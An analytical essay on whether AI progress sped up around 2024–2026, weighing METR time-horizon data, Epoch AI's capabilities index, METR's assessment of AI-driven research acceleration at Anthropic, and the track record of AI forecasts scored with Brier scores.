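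Later results did not fit the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its turning point. Two months after that point, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve implied a ceiling of roughly four and a half hours at most. Ge and colleagues dated their paper 9 February 2026. Later that month, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now puts at about 12 hours. METR had moved to its larger task set by then, but the effect of that change is probably too small to explain the gap. METR avoids fitting S-curves because small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings.

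The two-part model is harder to rule out. It also underestimated progress in early 2026, as did the seven-month doubling time. Extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon at that rate gives only about four hours by February. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially in November, four months after the forecasts should have diverged. This counts against a plateau in the summer of 2026, at least for tasks whose answers a computer can check.

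Tests without written reasoning give more direct evidence about base ability. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models answering straight away have a horizon of about three minutes, which has doubled roughly every year since 2019. METR's horizon has grown much faster, which supports Ge and colleagues' decision to treat reasoning separately. But yearly doubling up to GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, doesn't fit well with the idea that base ability began to level off in 2024.

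The more general point made by Ge and colleagues still holds. A series of breakthroughs can look like a smooth exponential, and the trend will last only as long as new breakthroughs keep coming. They say that the data can't show whether another is coming, and that forecasters need to know about the technology itself.

### Progress that a computer can mark

The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's study consist largely of programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in these subjects, which makes it easy both to train a model by reinforcement learning and to write a benchmark. The abilities that are easiest to measure are therefore often the easiest to improve. An index based on them could accelerate sharply while AI improved at a steady pace at everything else.

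METR's November update included some tasks that need more judgement. Its staff asked AI models to design new tests of AI and, Newsroom America reports, considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that the models are less capable at such tasks, but not that they are improving slowly. Showing that would require repeating the same tasks with later models.

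Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that AI has overtaken experts mainly on tasks that are narrow, clearly specified and easy to evaluate. Their counterexamples include Stanford HAI's finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. An index can include abilities such as housework only if somebody has built a suitable benchmark and tested enough models on it.

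Ho and colleagues tested how much their estimate of the pace of progress depends on which existing benchmarks they include. They recalculated their index 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random, and in 95% of cases the estimated pace was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to the original 0.55. They also found that models appeared slightly more able on benchmarks that leading companies advertise than on the others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

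These checks show that the result doesn't depend on any single benchmark, but not what would happen with benchmarks that nobody has written. The index also gives a benchmark's questions twice as much weight if the benchmark is split into two.

Gregory Lewis makes a more basic objection in *General capability* (2026). Showing that progress is accelerating requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, and he argues that AI ability has no such scale. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If units near the top of the scale represent less improvement than those lower down, steady progress will look like acceleration.

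Gradual acceleration is hard to establish from benchmark trends because stretching part of the scale can create or remove it. A sudden change in pace is more robust. If the pace doubles on a certain date, a smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after that date by the same factor, so the second is still twice the first. But real data are too sparse and noisy to show clearly whether a change was sudden.

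The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the models' results. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, although it rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

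The best models were crossing that easy stretch around the time METR's trend sped up. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 50 minutes in February 2025. Epoch AI had dated the speed-up to October 2024, between the two, so part of it could have come from the tasks. But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes, the points almost matched METR's published trend. The easy stretch therefore makes individual horizons misleading, but it probably doesn't account for the overall trend.

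### A jump, a faster pace or a continuing acceleration

People often report Epoch AI's finding as "AI progress is accelerating", but the study mainly shows that progress was faster after the change than before it. Suppose that an index had been rising by 8 points a year. It might jump by 5 points and then go back to its old rate. It might switch to a steady 15 points a year. Or its annual rate might start at 8 and keep climbing, by 14 points every year. This table shows the total gain since the change in each case:

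| Time since the change | One-off jump | New steady rate | Continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| 1 year | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 years | 21 | 30 | 44 |
| 3 years | 29 | 45 | 87 |

After a year, the three are within two points of each other. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro, one of the best models of late 2025, is about seven points wide, so scores like these couldn't distinguish them. Two years later, the totals differ by a factor of three. Forecasters most want to know what kind of change has happened soon after it happens, when the data are least informative.

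The best predictions in Epoch AI's study came from separate lines, which combine a jump with a new steady rate. If those lines describe progress correctly, it accelerated in 2024, but the trend gives no reason to expect another acceleration. Curves with a continually rising rate predicted almost as well, and they imply much faster progress in the future.

Further speed-ups after the first would support the idea that acceleration is continuing. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of a recent one at Anthropic. If both speed-ups are real, a single switch to a new steady rate can't explain them, though two separate switches could.

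## Was the impression of a speed-up in spring 2026 correct?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview, a model with dramatic hacking abilities, followed about two months later. It was natural for readers of AI newsletters that spring to conclude that progress had sped up, because they had seen three strong models from one company in quick succession.

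Unlike most impressions formed from the news, this one was properly tested. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed the evidence at the time and named the results that would help settle the question. In the autumn, METR examined Anthropic's internal records.

### What the evidence looked like in the spring

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote that "it feels like an acceleration" and then checked whether it was one. The benchmark evidence was mixed. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the trend that Epoch AI's capabilities index had followed since 2024. On Anthropic's version of the index (AECI), it represented about six months of progress in two. Todd guessed that Anthropic's version included more coding and more tasks that an AI agent carries out alone. A commenter replied that the outside estimates were just Anthropic's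 data converted to Epoch AI's scale, so the two results weren't independent.

One model can't show much about a trend anyway. Epoch AI's index has risen 15 points a year since 2024, which works out to 2.5 points in two months and 7.5 in six. Mythos Preview's score was therefore roughly 5 points above the trend, but Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single leading model can be seven points wide.

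Todd's favourite measure was revenue, because companies can't easily game it. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of the year, which is 81-fold if it continued for a year. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and a total can accelerate when neither company does:

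| Year | Company growing 3.5-fold a year | Company growing tenfold a year | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 315 | 100 | 415 | 4.2-fold |
| 3 | 1,103 | 1,000 | 2,103 | 5.1-fold |
| 4 | 3,859 | 10,000 | 13,859 | 6.6-fold |

The total grows faster each year only because the faster-growing company makes up more of it. Todd therefore wanted to know whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it had no more market share to take.

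The price of computing power had also just risen by 30% in four months, after usually falling by about 30% a year. Todd expected prices to rise if the value of AI workers grew faster than companies could build chips, but he thought this increase might be a blip caused by the popularity of Anthropic's coding tools.

He considered four explanations for Mythos Preview. First, it might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up on tests where it had lagged. Second, Anthropic might have trained it with an unusually large amount of computing power, which the company couldn't keep increasing at that rate. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large. Third, AI might be learning general skills that make ever longer tasks manageable. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

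Todd doubted the last explanation because the estimated effect was too small. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that AI had multiplied the researchers' productivity by about 1.6. Since research also needs computing power, Todd reckoned this would multiply the overall pace by only about 1.2. He thought a fluke or a large training run most plausible, but he ruled nothing out and concluded that it was too early to tell.

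### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had far better evidence. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time on the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes.

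Most of the team, though not everyone, agreed with the headline estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. It applies only to well-specified tasks, and the published figures vary a good deal:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
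| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption produced estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

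Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the speed-up is an illusion. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so a comparison with them understates its progress.

The unreleased models, which no newsletter could have listed, made the biggest difference to what outsiders could learn. METR dated each model from when most of Anthropic's employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. Including the internal models made that argument much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

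### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR reached its answer partly by ruling out other explanations. It was confident that Anthropic hadn't simply started increasing its training compute faster. It thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without it the pace would have reached only about 1.2.

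The 80% is a subjective guess. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and the public can't see METR's main reasons for its conclusion.

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other companies go faster. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Readers might therefore have disagreed even if everything had been published.

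METR's judgement still deserves to be taken seriously because, by Mowshowitz's account, the team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration and so wasn't confirming its own forecast. Anthropic's motives are harder to read, since a fast pace could attract both investors and regulators. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the industry to slow down.

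Anthropic's public account had made the speed-up sound smaller. Its August risk report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but conceded that the overall speed-up could plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version.

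The public wording was literally true of 1.97, but it would also have been true of 1.2. The measurements are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The distinction mattered because a doubled pace is part of the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

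### Twelve times faster, by emoji

Anthropic's researchers have reported much larger effects on their own work:

| Time | Best model in use | Reported effect on a researcher's own speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median); 2.5 times (mean) |
| Spring 2026 | Mythos Preview | 4 times (geometric mean) |
| October 2026 | An unreleased model | About 12 times (average) |

These figures probably reflect a real increase, but they aren't a sound basis for calculating a trend. The October result came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

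METR had been just as critical of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report to argue that its models couldn't yet automate research. METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence.

Only 18 people answered a survey about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with the respondents.

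Experiments have had their own selection problem, though they should be more reliable than surveys. METR had earlier found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower, using data from February to June 2025. It started a larger experiment that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they came to distrust its results because more and more developers declined to take part, not wanting to do any of their work without AI. If those developers benefit most from AI, leaving them out makes the average benefit look too small.

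METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. Surveys probably exaggerate the benefit of AI tools, while the best experiment probably understates it. The earlier finding of a slowdown applies to tools older than the three models that prompted the question.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

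Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, called it the most important news about AI risk in the past couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

Her argument starts from two sources of progress. Companies train models with more computing power, and they find better methods, called compute multipliers, that get more from the same computing power. Multiplying the two gives a model's "effective compute", so their growth rates add:

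*growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth in compute multipliers*

Suppose training compute and the multipliers each normally supply half of the growth. If total growth doubles but training compute grows no faster than before, the multipliers must supply 1.5 times the normal total instead of 0.5, which is three times as much. If they normally supply two-thirds, they need to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimated 2.5 to 3 times and widened this to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

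Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each. Making discovery 2 to 3 times faster through more labour alone would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra settled on a very uncertain figure of about 10 times as much.

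She noted that this closely matched the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The match is weak evidence, however, because her result depends heavily on the square root. If labour counted for 70% of discovery instead of half, the range of 4 to 9 would become about 2.7 to 4.8. At 30%, it would be about 10 to 39.

Cotra also claims that the acceleration could compound. If better models speed up the researchers who build the next ones, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But by her own reasoning, labour has to keep growing just to hold the pace at twice its old level. The forecast depends on AI's help growing faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, and one year at a faster pace can't show that it will.

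Mowshowitz accepted METR's findings but changed his forecasts only slightly. He hadn't expected others to be surprised, because people at OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same thing for months. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more when it released Opus 5.5. Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In this case, the companies' warnings were more accurate than a careful estimate by a sceptical outsider.

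### Did Anthropic speed up late?

The best objection is that AI agents may not have caused the speed-up. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, that the industry's earlier speed-up, which came with reasoning models, was really a speed-up at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. This second speed-up looks much like the first, which happened before agents were much use, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

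As with revenue, the industry's total record can mislead when the leader changes. Each company may have sped up once without the field speeding up twice. METR's caveats fit this explanation fairly well. It acknowledged that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could exaggerate the later increase, and that causes other than AI were probably important at first. The disagreement is mainly about what has kept the pace high since then. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still attributed it mostly to AI, but outsiders can't check METR's reasons.

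The shape of the change is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a one-off jump at Mythos Preview and found that the data fitted quite well if the pace afterwards was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the faster pace ten weeks later gave 1.69. On this view, the pace was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, but not against a jump followed by a smaller acceleration.

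Data from another company, OpenAI, make a general speed-up less certain. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) examines figures that OpenAI published in November. Its researchers' use of AI had risen about tenfold since July, and lines of code per contributor suggested an eightfold gain in productivity, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of chips could explain this, and researchers might be choosing better experiments, but the figures show that code output is a poor measure of research output.

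*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark forecasts with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from capabilities indexes suggested that by September the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam's estimates from the companies' own data come to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolations predicted.

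Part of that gap may come from the comparison itself. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction, not measured by METR, and critics told Naam that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Naam also had no equivalent data from Anthropic, which may be well ahead. But the gap is so large that METR's finding about well-specified tasks shouldn't be applied to research work in general.

### How Todd's questions turned out

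Todd had asked whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend. Taken together, Anthropic's later models stayed above the company's old trend, even before METR added the unreleased ones, which makes a pure fluke unlikely. Todd had also hoped for better estimates of AI's effect on researchers. METR's estimate is better informed than anything available in the spring, but the public cannot check much of it.

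His other three indicators could not by themselves have shown whether progress had sped up. He predicted that Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of about six hours at 80% reliability. That result would have shown that the model was good, but another score for the same model can't distinguish a one-time jump from a faster pace. Even without faster research, Anthropic's revenue could keep soaring if it was winning customers from rivals, and chip prices could keep rising if more people were using AI.

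His four explanations have fared differently:

| Todd's explanation for Mythos Preview | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| A fluke, or Anthropic catching up | A fluke now looks unlikely; catching up could still explain part of the change |
| An unusually large training run | METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause of the acceleration, but a one-off jump remains possible |
| General skills that make longer tasks manageable | METR's index results don't separate this from other causes |
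| AI making researchers much faster | Probably the main cause by October, according to METR; weaker evidence for the spring |

People who sensed a speed-up in the spring were therefore probably right, at least about Anthropic, and they noticed it months before METR could confirm it. But the quick succession of launches was weak evidence, since a company can release models more often without improving them any faster. The size of the Mythos Preview jump was better evidence, though it was only one result.

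People who also credited AI with speeding up its own development had even less evidence. METR thinks other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025, when the faster pace began. Todd's doubts were reasonable given the evidence he had, although the explanations he favoured now look incomplete. Either AI's contribution grew very quickly over the summer, or the spring estimate of 1.2 times was too low.

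Anthropic has since released a little more data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes the company's record of how well its models predict text and recent scores on its index. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, pointed out that an internal model scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. A commenter calculated that Anthropic's best internal score had risen by about 4.5 points in roughly two months, a rate of 27 points a year.

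That is close to the 29 points a year in METR's chart, so Anthropic seems to have kept up its faster pace without accelerating again. Two months is too short to rule out a further speed-up. At a steady 29 points a year, Anthropic's best internal model should score about 201 six months after the model that scored 186.3. A score well above that would be the first good sign that the acceleration is compounding.

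## Do systematic forecasts do better than forecasts built on news?

A systematic forecast uses a stated procedure to answer a defined question, so that other people can score it later. The prediction that Anthropic's best internal model will reach about 201 gives a number and a date, so anyone with access to Anthropic's figures can check it. Few of the forecasts that people draw from AI news give both.

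Forecasters make systematic forecasts in four main ways, and each supplies something that a running record of news usually lacks. A survey records what many informed people believe at about the same time, including people who would never write a newsletter. A tournament scores forecasts for accuracy. Trend extrapolation starts from a base rate, which here means the speed at which some measure has been changing. An explicit model has written assumptions, so if its forecast fails, its builders can look for the wrong assumption.

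### Scoring a probability

Tournament organisers commonly use the Brier score, the average squared gap between what a forecaster said and what happened:

*Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (p − o)²*

Here N is the number of questions, *p* is the probability the forecaster gave each event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 80% scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

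The Brier score, on which lower is better, gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If she believes an event has a 70% chance, she can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying 100%.

Brier scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions, because anyone can get a near-perfect score, close to zero, on easy ones. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5 on one shared set of questions. Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records, most of whom earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of IARPA's tournament on world events (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

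### What forecasters expected in 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a four-month forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

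By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
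| Best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the Brier scores are about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both groups would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. On the olympiad question, the scores are 0.95 and 0.84. The experts had thought a gold medal nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had, but the gap in scores looks small because the Brier rule distinguishes poorly between very low probabilities.

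These four questions are fewer than four separate tests, because one mistake, underestimating how fast language models would improve, could have produced all the misses. All four questions also resolved the same way, so an enthusiast who gave each a 90% chance would have scored 0.01. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

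Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. FRI points out that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that expertise and careful discussion always beat trend extrapolation.

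### 2050 and 2047

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a continuing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which it published in June 2026, gives the results of a survey from April and May. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

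People who quote these dates often leave out how FRI defined AGI. The definition requires an AI system on sale that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by human performance in 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour, and more than half of the panel must agree that such a system exists.

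The dates are conditional too. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if it does. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts put the 75% point at 2065, so the date with an even chance overall is in the late 2050s. (Medians from separate questions don't always combine this neatly.)

One of FRI's forecasts can be checked much sooner. FRI asked for the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. If the record doubled every 131 days, the rate METR estimated in January for tasks completed with 50% reliability, it would reach nearly six hours by the end of the year. The experts' forecast implies doubling about every seven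 months, close to METR's original long-run rate, so they seem to have expected the recent speed-up to fade.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR gave Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The median expert had predicted that AI would reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster had predicted 2028. At the 131-day rate, AI would reach them in early 2027.

Asking the same people the same question twice also shows how much a year of news has changed their minds. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average barely changed.

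Few systematic forecasts directly address acceleration. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) did, but it was a pilot with only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. Most forecasts estimate when AI will reach a certain level, and a forecaster could give an early date without expecting progress to accelerate.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answers of 2,778 of them in October 2023. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2047, provided that science continued undisrupted. In the survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

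When the survey asked instead about the full automation of every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines that are better at every task. Such machines could presumably do every job, so the difference comes mostly from the wording. Quoting only one of these dates is about as selective as choosing which stories to put in a newsletter.

Organisers also make choices when they combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each set and then merge the curves, and both steps need judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The average is 35% and the median is 10%, so the same answers could produce two quite different headline figures.

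The forecast dates for some of the survey's nearer milestones are now approaching. The 2023 respondents gave at least an even chance that AI would be able to fine-tune a language model by 2028. The agents in PostTrainBench were already doing a version of this in April 2026, though not as well as human researchers. Forecasts from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers were much less accurate on mathematics. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came about 28 years earlier, in September 2026, and the Riemann proof followed in November.

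Even with a median of 2054, each researcher may have given 2026 a probability of a few per cent, and unlikely things sometimes happen. But forecasters who judge their own uncertainty correctly should see some AI capabilities arrive earlier than they expected and others later, and these panels have mostly been surprised by early arrivals.

### People who follow AI news and give numbers

A survey run by the AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments, comes closest to testing people who follow the news. It recruited its 421 forecasters mainly through X and a monthly newsletter. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

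| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
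| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

(Where the table gives two starting scores, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.)

The readers recruited by the AI Digest did well on benchmarks, badly underestimated revenue, and expected the public to worry more than it did. Their FrontierMath forecast is particularly impressive beside those of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) panel. They had already predicted 40% by the end of 2025 when Todd joined that panel in August 2025 and predicted 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's other forecasts. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score 60% or more by 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test. By Todd's figures,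 AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

This is evidence that following AI closely helps with short-run forecasts of AI, but it doesn't support forecasts built on news, because the respondents were given a defined question and a starting score and asked for a number. Epoch AI also found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. FRI found something similar in 2022, when accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risks. Correctly predicting next year's benchmark scores therefore doesn't show that a person's date for AGI is better than anyone else's.

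Todd also compared forecasts of the economy. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters, including Todd, had correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Someone who predicted mass unemployment from the benchmark scores would have been less accurate than the panel.

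### Kurzweil, and 95 predictions of human-level AI

People have made dated public predictions about AI for decades, and some researchers have later scored them. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts. Current predictions also closely resembled earlier ones that had already failed.

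If people say "about twenty years" in every decade, their forecasts tell us little about how close the technology is. The same worry applies to modern surveys. The 2023 survey gave a date of 2047, and FRI's experts gave 2050 in 2026, each 24 years ahead. These dates may still be right.

Armstrong also organised volunteers to check the predictions Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. They judged somewhat under half of his predictions for 2009 to be true or mostly true, while Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86%. They judged about a quarter of his predictions for 2019 to be true or mostly true, and more than half to be false. This record is poor, but it is far more informative than that of a writer who only says that the singularity is near. Kurzweil's most famous forecast, that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, is still open and may well prove more accurate than the researchers' median forecast.

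AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks more recent claims. By September, five of its eleven predictions had been graded, and only one of those five had come true. That seems to contradict Todd, who found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. He suggested that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

Both can be right. The site records the "loudest" predictions and grades them as hits or misses, so a forecast that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never does. Predictions with early dates are also settled first. Suppose ten people predict the same breakthrough, one for each year from 2024 to 2033, and it happens in 2030. At the end of 2026, three predictions will have been settled, all of them misses, and a reader might conclude that the whole group was badly mistaken.

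The verdict on a forecast can also depend on how the grading rule is worded. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. The Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth settles the question of jobs, but grading the forecast on diagnostic accuracy could have led to a different verdict.

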